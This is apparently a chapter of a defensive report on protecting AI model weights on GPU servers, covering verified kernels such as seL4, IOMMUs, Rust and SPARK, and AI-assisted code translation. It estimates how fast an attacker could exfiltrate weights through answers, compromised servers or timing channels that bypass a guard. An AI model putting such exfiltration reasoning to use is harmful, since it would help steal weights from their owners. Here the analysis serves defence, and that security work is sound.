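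The guard can still limit how much data leaves. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and a server produces 5,000 tokens a second, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text. If an attacker received every answer and the answers carried nothing but weights, the theft would take a little over three years. With 100 compromised servers sending different parts, it would take about 12 days. A limit on each customer helps more. At ten million tokens a day, one account would need 137 years, though an attacker with a thousand accounts would need only 50 days. To be useful against a state, the limits therefore have to cover the whole cluster, and the operator has to detect groups of accounts under common control.

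*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, by Pauls, Haas and Verma, presents a design that moves the separation into the chip itself. Each AI accelerator sits on its own tile with its own memory. A microkernel decides which tiles may communicate, and a small hardware unit on every tile enforces those decisions. This unit takes up less than 10 per cent of the accelerator tile's area. The accelerator is much slower than those in data centers, at 32 billion operations a second, and the design targets devices such as home voice assistants. An accelerator in use remains part of the trusted code base, because the hardware limits where the accelerator can send data but can't prevent it from misusing the data it receives.

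## What does a verified kernel such as seL4 prove, and what does it leave out?

The partitioned server described above needs a separation kernel without usable flaws. At the illustrative density used earlier, a kernel of 10,000 lines has a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and testing cannot show that it contains none. A formal proof can, under stated assumptions. It shows that the code does only what a written specification permits, and a computer checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel whose developers finished proving its C code correct on 29 July 2009. The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, states in *seL4 News* that it was the first with a machine-checked proof of its code.

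### How the chain of proofs works

The chain starts with the abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation does. It continues through a more detailed design and the C code to the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. The developers used a proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, for the proofs down to the C code. A person works out each proof, and a small core of Isabelle/HOL checks it.

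The central theorem, functional correctness, is that the C code does only what the specification allows. Let *c* be a state of the machine running the C code and *a* a state in the specification, and let R(*a*, *c*) mean that the two describe the same situation. Whenever R(*a*, *c*) holds and the C code can go from *c* to *c′*, the specification must allow a step from *a* to some *a′* for which R(*a′*, *c′*) holds. For example, if an operation should copy a ten-word message from one program to another but the C code copied eleven words, memory would end up in a state that matches no state the specification allows, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore rules out buffer overflows, null pointer errors, memory leaks and undefined behavior in the C code it covers.

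The binary correctness proof removes the compiler from the trusted code. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the developers compile the kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The C language is also ambiguous, so the compiler may give a line a different meaning from the one the proof assumes. A separate set of tools therefore proves that the compiled kernel behaves the same as the C code. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behavior would make this step fail.

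Three security theorems about seL4 cover integrity, availability and confidentiality. They depend on capabilities, which are tokens that give a program a particular right to a particular object, such as reading one page of memory. Integrity means that a program can't change data unless its capabilities allow it. Availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means that it can't learn another program's data except through a permitted flow, which is similar to Rushby's condition that an operation for the red partition leaves the black one unchanged. The developers proved these theorems about the specification, and functional correctness extends them to the code.

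The theorems hold only if the designer sets up the system correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity fails if the designer gives isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that a special scheduler keeps apart. Some configurations come with a verified program that sets up the machine at boot to match a written list of rights, but the designer can still get that list wrong.

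### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs apply to specific builds of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, later announcements, and *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The fast path is optimized code for the kernel's most common operations.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
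|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Yes | Yes, complete since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |
| 64-bit x86, hosting virtual machines | No | No | No |
| One kernel serving several cores | No | No | No |

Most GPU servers use x86 processors, for which seL4's proofs are weakest. NVIDIA's Linux driver also needs a Linux kernel, so on seL4 it would have to run in a virtual machine, and on x86 that requires a configuration with no proof. A company that wanted the security theorems would do better with a 64-bit Arm server. NVIDIA sells Arm processors for use with its GPUs, but the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists mostly small boards for embedded devices. The 64-bit Arm proof was originally for one of these, NVIDIA's Jetson TX2.

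Moving seL4 to an Arm server takes more than recompiling it. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Schwyn of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, explains that the Arm version of the kernel is compiled for a fixed memory layout, whereas an Arm server reports its layout only at startup. He proposes moving such decisions out of the kernel into separate startup software. The proofs may be easier to move, since the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* now lists verification support for all Arm platforms.

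The largest gap for a GPU server is that the proofs cover only one processor core. When one kernel serves several cores, another core can change the kernel's data halfway through an operation, so a proof has to cover every way the steps might interleave. Lewis (2024) describes a plan to avoid this problem with a multikernel, in which every core runs its own copy of seL4. The plan lets engineers use several cores early and adds assurance in stages. Completion is due in the third quarter of 2028, according to the roadmap.

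The multikernel may also be faster. Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the summit abstracts that a single shared kernel needs a lock, which adds around 50 per cent overhead to critical operations.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted. On Arm, the kernel contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware. About 1,200 lines of boot code run before the proofs apply. The processor must behave as its formal model predicts and must not have been tampered with. The kernel must also manage its caches correctly, including the cache of recent address translations. Part of the argument about virtual memory depends on people having identified all the necessary conditions, because the proof assistant can't check that the list is complete.

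The assembly and boot code total about 1,540 lines. At the illustrative density, they would have a 98.5 per cent chance of containing no usable flaw. That may be too optimistic, because code that controls hardware directly is unusually easy to get wrong.

The remaining assumptions concern devices that use DMA and, for confidentiality only, channels that the hardware model leaves out. The proofs also depend on the logic behind Isabelle/HOL being consistent and the checker working correctly. The foundation considers a flaw in either much less likely than a problem in the other assumptions.

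### Where flaws have turned up

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, across about 10,000 lines and more than 15 years of use. But it has found small defects in every class of unverified code. The table lists flaws from three sets of the foundation's release notes, *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

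| Component | Fixed in | Consequence | Relation to the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine support, multicore Arm | 13.0.0 | Kernel crash | Unverified configuration |
| Virtual machine support, x86 | 14.0.0 | Kernel crash | Unverified configuration |
| Virtual machine support, 64-bit x86 | 16.0.0 | Attacker's code runs with the kernel's privileges | Unverified configuration |
| Cache maintenance, 32-bit Arm | 16.0.0 | Kernel crash | Assumed code in a verified configuration |
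| Switching between programs, Arm hypervisor mode | 16.0.0 | A program can overwrite one register of another | Assumed code in a verified configuration |

Only the x86 flaw fixed in 16.0.0 would clearly have let an attacker reach weights in another partition. It had been present since version 13.0.0, in code that an x86 GPU host would need to run Linux. The two flaws in verified Arm configurations were in code that the proofs assume is correct, and neither would have revealed weights by itself. Engineers found some of the other problems fixed in 16.0.0 while extending the proofs to a new scheduling feature.

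For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover and fixed more security problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. The audit gives more reason to trust the proofs' assumptions, but the fixes show that years of use had not exposed every error in the unproved code.

CompCert, a C compiler with a functional correctness proof, shows the same pattern. Researchers tested it against other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages of the kind they had found in every other compiler. According to the blog kirancodes.me, the same tests did find bugs in CompCert's unverified front end.

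Even a small kernel lacks comparable protection without a proof. Heiser cites critical flaws in three commercial microkernel-based systems, including Green Hills' INTEGRITY, a relative of the certified INTEGRITY-178B. He also mentions a 2021 hacking event at which nobody managed to compromise a drone running seL4, though a short public contest is weak evidence of what a state could do in several years.

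### Why a GPU strains the DMA assumption

The functional correctness theorem assumes that only the processor and its memory management unit access memory directly, so devices that use direct memory access (DMA) must be absent or never misbehave. According to the seL4 Foundation, an ordinary driver running outside the kernel can't break the kernel's security, but a driver for a DMA device can, so its developers have to verify it for the proof to still apply.

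A GPU driver tells the GPU which memory addresses to read or write. seL4's page tables limit which memory programs on the processor can reach, but they don't apply to the GPU. If an attacker takes over the driver and supplies an address in kernel memory, the GPU can overwrite the kernel's records of who may access what. The kernel's code would still be correct, but it would enforce permissions the attacker had written.

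A GPU server can't ban DMA as the designers of the British separation kernel did. Verifying the driver isn't realistic either, because NVIDIA's open kernel driver has about 110 times as many lines as the C code covered by the original seL4 proof, and it shares control of the GPU with closed firmware.

An IOMMU checks each device's memory requests against a table and blocks any address that the table doesn't allow. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, already runs unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines and uses an IOMMU to confine their devices. A GPU driver could run the same way. The kernel's safety would then depend on the IOMMU and its tables, and faults in the driver wouldn't endanger the other partitions.

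However, none of seL4's verified configurations covers the IOMMU. The code that manages it has to restrict each GPU before the GPU can issue its first request. When a partition gives up memory, the code must revoke the GPU's access and clear any copy of the permission from the IOMMU's cache before another partition uses that memory. Traffic that passes directly between GPUs, or between a GPU and a network card, needs separate controls because it may never reach the IOMMU. UNSW researchers are working on a cleaner model for IOMMU support. Until that support is proved correct, the main assumption behind seL4's proof will depend on unverified code on any host with GPUs.

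Confining the GPU protects the kernel, the guard and the other partitions, but not the weights in the GPU's memory, which the driver can still read.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem covers information that programs can store in places the model includes, such as memory and registers, but it does not cover timing channels. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, points out that memory protection alone can't close these channels, because accessing memory changes the state of the processor's caches. If two partitions share a cache, one can affect how long the other's memory accesses take, and the other can measure the difference.

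On an AI host, an attacker who controls both the serving engine and the network partition could use a timing channel to send data between them, bypassing the guard and its limit on the length of answers. The table shows how long it would take to move two terabytes of weights or a 256-bit encryption key at three illustrative speeds.

| Speed of the channel | Two terabytes of weights | A 256-bit key |
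|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a second | 507 years | A quarter of a second |
| 100,000 bits a second | 5 years | A few thousandths of a second |
| 1,000,000 bits a second | 185 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Slow channels are therefore a serious danger to keys but only a modest one to weights, unless the attacker can use many servers at once. Running the network partition on a separate machine from the partitions that handle secrets can reduce both risks. On a shared machine, seL4 would need time protection, meaning kernel mechanisms that prevent one partition's activity from affecting another's timing. Sison's group has built some of these mechanisms, including one-way communication meant to leave no timing channel in the reverse direction, but is still working on the proof.

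### What a proof costs

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Heiser, drawing on a later paper by Klein and colleagues, reports that the first proof took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools and theories, and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. That is about 24 lines of proof for each line of C, or one person-year for every 770 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines as the developers added properties and processors.

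The effort of verifying a kernel probably grows faster than its code. Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, who found that effort rises with the square of the size of the specification. One reason is that a kernel's functions depend on shared facts, such as that every page table belongs to exactly one program. A new function must preserve every existing fact, and developers must check each new fact against every existing function. A design with ten times as many functions and ten times as many facts has a hundred times as many combinations to check.

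The table scales the effort of seL4's first proof both ways. The last column assumes that the specification grows in proportion to the code, which would overstate the effort for code full of repetitive definitions.

| Lines of code | Lines of proof, linear | Person-years, linear | Person-years, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 200,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 20,000 | 470,000 | 26 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 million | 129 | 1,520 |
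| 1,000,000 | 23.5 million | 1,290 | 152,000 |

The second row matches the separation kernel, guard and decryption code of the AI host in the previous section. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, verifying that code would cost between $10 million and $24 million, well below the estimated $78 million for training GPT-4. Verifying a million-line driver would cost about $500 million by the linear estimate and about $60 billion by the quadratic one.

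Splitting the code into modules can lower the quadratic estimate. In theory, dividing a specification into *k* equal parts that engineers can prove separately cuts the effort to 1/*k*. A nearly perfect division of the million-line driver into 118 modules the size of seL4 would bring the effort back down to the linear estimate of 1,290 person-years. Heiser calls this kind of saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would together be larger than the original. A driver would also need a new proof for every change, and NVIDIA changes its driver often.

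The seL4 developers have long proposed a cheaper way to verify large systems. NICTA, the Australian research center where they then worked, describes running the system as separate components on a small verified kernel and verifying only the trusted ones. LionsOS follows this approach, and most components in Heiser's example system have fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. Because seL4 enforces the boundaries between components, engineers can verify each one separately, and early trials with automatic tools look promising. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

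Code size understates the difficulty of verifying a driver, because the proof also needs a formal description of the device. Murphy of UNSW says in the summit abstracts that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so his team extracts its descriptions from the design of an open-source chip. Engineers from Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver using a description they derived from Intel's datasheet. Nobody outside NVIDIA has the complete design of its GPUs, and a GPU is far more complicated than an Ethernet controller.

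### Verified isolation in commercial products

Large companies have begun to apply similar methods to hypervisors. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine with its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small Rust component that takes over the isolation of customers' virtual machines. According to AWS, formal proofs show that it isolates the machines from each other and from AWS's own staff. As in a system built on seL4, most of the surrounding code can remain unproved if the component that controls memory is correct. Customers must still trust the processor, its firmware, and everything inside their own virtual machines, including any GPU driver and serving engine.

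Google's pKVM, a small hypervisor for Android phones, serves a similar purpose. It protects the memory of certain virtual machines even if an attacker takes over Android's main Linux kernel. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had received a SESIP Level 5 certificate, the top level of a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. At this level, evaluators look for flaws and try to attack the product with the skills and resources of a very capable opponent. The certificate is strong evidence of security for a commercial hypervisor, but it does not prove that all of pKVM's code meets a specification.

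Academic projects have also produced verified kernels in Rust. Atmosphere, a microkernel with a few thousand lines of executable code, uses Verus, a tool that lets programmers write specifications beside the code and uses a solver to check the code against them. Atmosphere needed far fewer lines of proof than seL4, partly because Rust's rules already prevent many memory errors. Its developers prove that the kernel's operations match their specification. They still have to trust the Rust compiler, Verus and its solver, whereas seL4's binary proof removes the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

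Of these products, Neutrality's Atoll comes closest to an AI host built on seL4. The company describes it as a virtualization platform for ordinary servers that extends seL4's proofs to isolate customers' workloads from each other. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC are instead using seL4 inside a protected virtual machine, where the operating system must be trusted even under confidential computing. They have replaced most of the usual startup software with a minimal loader and are adding attestation.

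### Proofs written by AI

The cost estimates above assume that people write the proofs. In early 2026, researchers reported that a language model trained for this work had proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, up from 27.06 per cent in earlier attempts. It also proved 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems from three other security projects. Nobody has to trust the model, because Isabelle checks every step of its proofs.

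If such tools halved the work, the 20,000-line host would need between 13 and 30 person-years. The million-line driver would still need at least 650, or 76,000 on the quadratic estimate. The saving is probably smaller than half, because the theorems that a model can't prove are likely to be the harder ones. The test also used theorems that people had already written, and a large part of verifying a new system is stating the theorems and finding the intermediate facts their proofs depend on.

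Specifications are harder to hand over to AI than proofs, because no formal check can show whether a specification captures what people want. If engineers proved that a guard limits the length of each answer, an attacker could still extract the weights through millions of short answers without invalidating the proof. Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes a project in which AI agents produce models, code and proofs for systems on seL4. He keeps people involved in the design, in stating and validating the required properties, and in audits.

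AI agents also wrote most of lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in the programming language Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who used Claude to attack it. In 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the library's own code but found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems. It used a size given in the file without checking it, so a malicious file could exhaust the machine's memory. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. A guard written in Lean would add that runtime to the trusted code for the weights, even if every theorem about the guard were true.

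## How many flaws would memory-safe languages remove?

Engineers can prove a small kernel or a guard correct, but proving a driver with several hundred thousand lines correct takes too much work. For code that large, they can use a memory-safe language to reduce the number of flaws per line. Python and Java are memory-safe, but both need a large runtime that cleans up memory while the program runs, which rarely suits a kernel or firmware. Rust gives the same protection without that runtime, so it is the main candidate to replace C and C++ there.

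### How Rust prevents memory errors

Suppose a serving engine written in C allocates a buffer for a user's request and gives a thread that waits for the GPU a pointer to that buffer. The user disconnects, and another part of the engine frees the buffer. The waiting thread then writes its answer into memory that now belongs to a different request, which is a use-after-free bug.

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value. At any moment, a value can have either many read-only references or one that can change it. The engine above wouldn't compile. Its author would have to give the thread ownership of the buffer, or let both parts share it through a counter that delays the release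 until both have finished.

Out-of-bounds access needs a different defense, because the compiler usually can't know which element of an array a program will access. Rust stores each array's length with its references and checks every index against it at run time, except where the compiler can show that the check is unnecessary. If the index is too large, the program stops. An attacker who could have corrupted memory in a C program can then only crash the Rust one, and on a server that runs one fixed program, the crash also alerts operators that something is wrong.

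These rules don't prevent memory leaks or wrong results.

### Unsafe code in drivers

Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer can do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer or calling a function written in C. The programmer is responsible for getting these right, but the compiler still applies its other rules.

Drivers need unsafe code for two main reasons. First, a device's registers appear to the processor as memory addresses, but the compiler has no record of anything stored there, so the driver has to turn a bare number into a pointer. Second, the compiler tracks only what the processor does, so it can't catch the use-after-free that occurs when a driver releases a buffer while the GPU is still writing to it by DMA.

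Kernel developers put unsafe Rust operations in small wrappers that ordinary code can call safely. Google (2022) reported from its experience with Java, which also needs some unsafe code, that small snippets of C and C++ are much simpler to review than larger bodies of code. In *Nova*, Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) describe how their Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs uses new kernel wrappers for device access and DMA as other developers finish them. Building such a demanding driver also gives those developers feedback on the wrappers.

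A Rust wrapper can make sure that a buffer exists for as long as the GPU uses it, but it can't always check that a GPU command contains the right address. A GPU driver in Rust therefore still needs an IOMMU, just as a driver on seL4 does.

### What Google measured on Android

Google has published the most field data on Rust. It started by using Rust for new Android code and left most of the old C and C++ in place. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's developers now add slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++ to the platform. The table gives Vander Stoep's comparisons.

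| Measure | Rust compared with C and C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Medium and large changes withdrawn after merging (rollbacks) | About a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Time in code review | About 25% less than C++ |
| Revisions before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer than C++ |

In 2025, memory errors made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Their number had dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

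The density of 0.2 comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks with pages that no program can access. Because the estimate rests on one flaw, the true density could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.005 and 1.1 per million lines, if flaws occur at random. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

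The data also helps answer the most common objection to Rust, that its unsafe blocks bring the old problems back. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as flawed as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory errors, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep thinks the compiler checks that still apply in unsafe blocks, the small wrappers around them and the extra attention from reviewers all help explain the difference, but says nobody knows for sure.

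### Are new code and old code comparable?

The comparison of 1,000 with 0.2 flaws per million lines overstates Rust's advantage in two ways. The C and C++ figure counts flaws that people found over many years, while most of the Rust is newer and researchers have had less time to examine it. Google's 2022 post also gave a density above one flaw per 1,000 lines only for "many" components, and it named media, Bluetooth and NFC, which attackers and researchers study especially closely. Even if ordinary C code has a tenth of that density and people have so far found only a tenth of the memory errors in the Rust, the difference is still fiftyfold, at 100 against 2 per million lines.

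In 2024, Google estimated that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people had already found and fixed many of the older code's flaws. Google could therefore reduce Android's memory errors quickly by writing much of its new code in Rust, without a mass rewrite of the old code.

Writing only new code in a memory-safe language such as Rust would also suit GPU drivers and machine learning libraries, which change quickly. This policy would reduce the number of new flaws, but it does less against an attacker who already has a stock of exploits, because those target the old code. Half of the exploits in RAND's study survived for more than five years, so a company could remain exposed to old flaws for years after adopting the policy.

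The rollback figures are fairer because Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. Some bias probably remains, since C++ changes are more likely to touch old, tangled components. But developers roll back changes for all kinds of mistakes, so these figures are the best hint in Google's data that Rust also reduces errors unrelated to memory.

Android's other vulnerabilities did not go away with its memory errors. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities in 2019, so the 223 memory errors that year imply about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds. By 2024 the share was 24 per cent. If there were between 30 and 50 memory errors that year, there were between 95 and 160 vulnerabilities of other kinds. Android grew in those years and people searched harder for flaws, so Rust didn't cause the increase.

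### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux began accepting Rust code as an experiment in version 6.1, released in December 2022. In December 2025 the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the experimental label, which made Rust a permanent part of the kernel. The core and nearly all drivers are still written in C. Android's first kernel with Rust enabled was based on Linux 6.12, and Google shipped its first production Rust driver with it.

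The first CVE for Rust code in the kernel also dates from December 2025. CVE-2025-68260 is a race condition in the Rust version of Binder, which Android programs use to communicate with each other. Two threads could change the same list at once, which corrupted memory and could crash the system. The mistake was in an unsafe operation, where the programmer had written down an assumption about the list that did not always hold.

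Greg Kroah-Hartman noted that the kernel's developers had assigned 159 other CVE numbers that day, all for C code. This count is weak evidence of how many flaws each language has per line, because the kernel has far more C than Rust. The case is more useful for showing how Rust narrows the search for memory errors. A reviewer of Rust code can start with the unsafe blocks and the code they depend on, whereas a reviewer of a C driver has to consider every line.

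### Rust drivers for GPUs

For a GPU server, the most important Rust project in the kernel is Nova, a driver for NVIDIA GPUs that engineers from NVIDIA and Red Hat are building. Its nova-core component handles the hardware and firmware, while ordinary programs use its nova-drm component. Two more components cover virtual GPUs and firmware management. Krummrich and Hubbard explain that Rust's types enforce the boundaries between the components when the driver is compiled. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* page, when a host divides a GPU among virtual machines, most of the driver can run inside each virtual machine, so little of it has to run on the host.

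Nova can't yet run an AI model. It starts the firmware on GPU generations from Turing (2018) to Blackwell, and some basic functions work, according to *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, ilSoftware.it's October 2026 report on a talk by the developers. CUDA is on the list of future work. Nova also doesn't offer the interfaces of NVIDIA's current kernel driver, so NVIDIA will have to adapt the user-mode software. Part of the support for virtual GPUs is arriving in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6, according to Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026).

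Nova is meant to eventually replace the open driver that NVIDIA maintains outside Linux, which has about 935,000 lines of source. Their sizes aren't yet comparable, because Nova lacks most of the older driver's functions. A finished Nova should be much smaller, since it supports only GPUs with a GSP and can leave most of the work to the firmware that runs on it. But that firmware is NVIDIA's closed binary, and Nova can't start a GPU without it. Replacing the host's driver with one written in Rust would remove memory errors from the driver but leave the firmware unchanged.

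| Kernel driver | GPUs | Main language | Runs CUDA? | Needs closed firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's open driver | NVIDIA, Turing and later | C | Yes | Yes |
| Nova | NVIDIA, Turing to Blackwell | Rust | Not yet | Yes |
| nvdriver | NVIDIA, Maxwell to Rubin (mostly little tested) | Rust, with some C | Yes | Yes |
| Tyr | Arm Mali | Rust | No | Yes |

An unofficial project called nvdriver shows that a driver written mostly in Rust can already run CUDA. Its developer, Eric Hartford, used AI to work out how NVIDIA's driver behaves and replaced its main kernel module. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* lists PyTorch and cuDNN among the software that, according to the developers, runs on it unmodified. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* notes that users still need NVIDIA's firmware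 and user-mode driver. The project is experimental, and it would be unwise to trust it with valuable weights. It also aims to remove NVIDIA's restrictions and lets other devices access GPU memory directly, which adds possible ways for the weights to leak.

Tyr is a similar effort for Arm's Mali GPUs. Courbot, Krummrich and colleagues, who ran a workshop on Nova in December 2025, describe it as an initiative of Arm and Collabora, an open-source software consultancy. Google also takes part. Mali GPUs are mostly used in phones and other small devices, so Tyr won't help an AI data center directly. But it uses the same kernel wrappers as Nova, and a mistake in a shared wrapper is more likely to be found if two teams with different hardware depend on it.

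### SPARK in NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA has used another language, SPARK, for some of the firmware that Nova depends on. SPARK is a subset of Ada, which the American military commissioned for its own systems. Programmers state what each function requires and guarantees, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets those conditions. SPARK combines memory safety with formal verification, which *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) ranks above memory-safe languages alone.

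The basic SPARK proof shows that code has no run-time errors, meaning that it never reads or writes outside an array, overflows a number, divides by zero or uses a variable before setting it. Rust would detect a bad index while the program runs and stop the program, whereas SPARK's proof shows before release that no input can produce one. This matters for code that starts a GPU, because a crash there could leave the device unusable.

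According to AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools, NVIDIA began with a trial in 2018, when a small team converted two security-sensitive programs from C to SPARK within about three months. By 2022, more than 50 NVIDIA developers had trained in the language. They used it for boot code, firmware signature checks and parts of an isolation kernel.

Proving the absence of run-time errors is a narrower result than seL4's proof of functional correctness. A program that accepted every signature could still be free of run-time errors. Engineers can also prove properties such as "the loader never starts firmware whose signature check failed", but only if they specify them first. The firmware's source is closed, so outsiders can't rerun the proofs or see which properties they cover. Even a perfect signature check shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware, and the much larger program that then runs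 on the GSP can still contain flaws.

### Translating old code automatically

Most of the trusted code on a GPU server is written in C and C++, and translating it by hand would take years. Programs can convert C to Rust, but a direct translation keeps C's pointers, so it is largely unsafe code. The hard part is recovering information that the C code doesn't state, such as which function must release a block of memory or how long an array is.

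DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) funds research on this problem with both AI and older methods. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a dedicated nonprofit that would use such tools to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It would start with parsers, network protocols and system utilities that have few maintainers and enough tests to check the result.

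The best evidence that this could work is a single port from 2026. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of an Anthropic model translated it into Rust in 11 days. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result. But Anthropic does rely on the new version. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a Bun version number that the project had not yet released.

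Nobody proved that the Rust version behaves like the Zig one. Sumner relied on several kinds of checking.

| Check | Extent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's existing tests, written in a third language | Up to 1.39 million assertions per platform, all passing on six platforms before the merge | Behavior that no test covers |
| Review by other copies of the model | At least two reviewers per change, who saw only the new code and looked for faults | Mistakes that all copies of the model tend to make |
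| Security review by AI | 11 rounds after the merge | The same |
| Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs | 100 billion runs of the parsers, leading to about 15 proposed fixes | Code outside the parsers, and wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Human reading | Sumner read many files side by side | Most of the million added lines |

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the port carried over an indexing error from the Zig version. The Rust program stopped, whereas the Zig build for Linux and macOS would have written past the end of the array.

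The reviewers also caught a use-after-free that the Rust compiler had accepted. The new code passed a block of memory to a C library for later use, then freed it too early. About 4 per cent of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, most of which are single lines that deal with C or C++. The port also left Bun's large JavaScript engine in C++.

At Bun's price per line, translating the 935,000 lines of NVIDIA's open driver would cost about $290,000. Checking the result would be much harder than it was for Bun, whose tests run on any ordinary computer, because a driver's tests need every supported GPU and have to cover rare timing and hardware faults. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because developers keep adding features to the original in the meantime, but an 11-day rewrite like Bun's leaves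 little time for that. Only NVIDIA has the source needed to translate CUDA's closed libraries and the GPU firmware.

The Great Refactor would have less checking per line than Bun had. Its budget pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate translations of 100 million lines over five years, so each would have to approve more than 5,000 lines every working day. The budget also includes $5 million for AI services. Translating that much code at Bun's price per line would cost $31 million, though prices may fall. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that even extensive tests may not establish that a translation is equivalent to the original, so they also propose expert review and automatic comparison of the two versions' behavior.

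### From 100 flaws to 30

A common estimate is that 70 per cent of serious flaws in C and C++ code are memory errors. Kramer and colleagues trace this figure to Microsoft, which counted all the vulnerabilities it catalogued, and to Google's Chromium browser project, which counted serious security bugs. They also cite a more recent estimate of about 50 per cent.

Suppose a system has 100 usable flaws, 70 per cent of which are memory errors, and a rewrite removes all the memory errors without adding any other flaws. Thirty usable flaws remain. The table applies the earlier model of flaw density to this rewrite for systems of different sizes.

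| Expected usable flaws before | After | Chance of none before | Chance of none after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10 | 3 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 37% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 90% | 97% |

For the large system, the benefit depends on what share of the flaws the attacker knows. An attacker who knows 2 per cent would have 0.6 flaws on average instead of two, and the chance of having none would rise from 14 to 55 per cent. A state that knows half would have 15 instead of 50. The rewrite would slow the state down and leave it fewer spare flaws, but wouldn't keep it out.

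Small barriers gain much more, because their failure probabilities multiply. If each of eight independent barriers has one expected flaw, the chance that all eight have at least one is about 2.5 per cent. If each has 0.3 expected flaws, the chance falls to 0.002 per cent. A company with a limited number of Rust engineers should therefore assign them to the guard, the decryption code and the code that manages the IOMMU before the serving engine.

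The 70 per cent figure is also a poor fit for some layers of a GPU server. It describes C and C++ programs, and much of the machine learning stack is written in Python, which is already memory-safe. Memory-safe languages would have prevented at most three of the nine documented flaws listed earlier.

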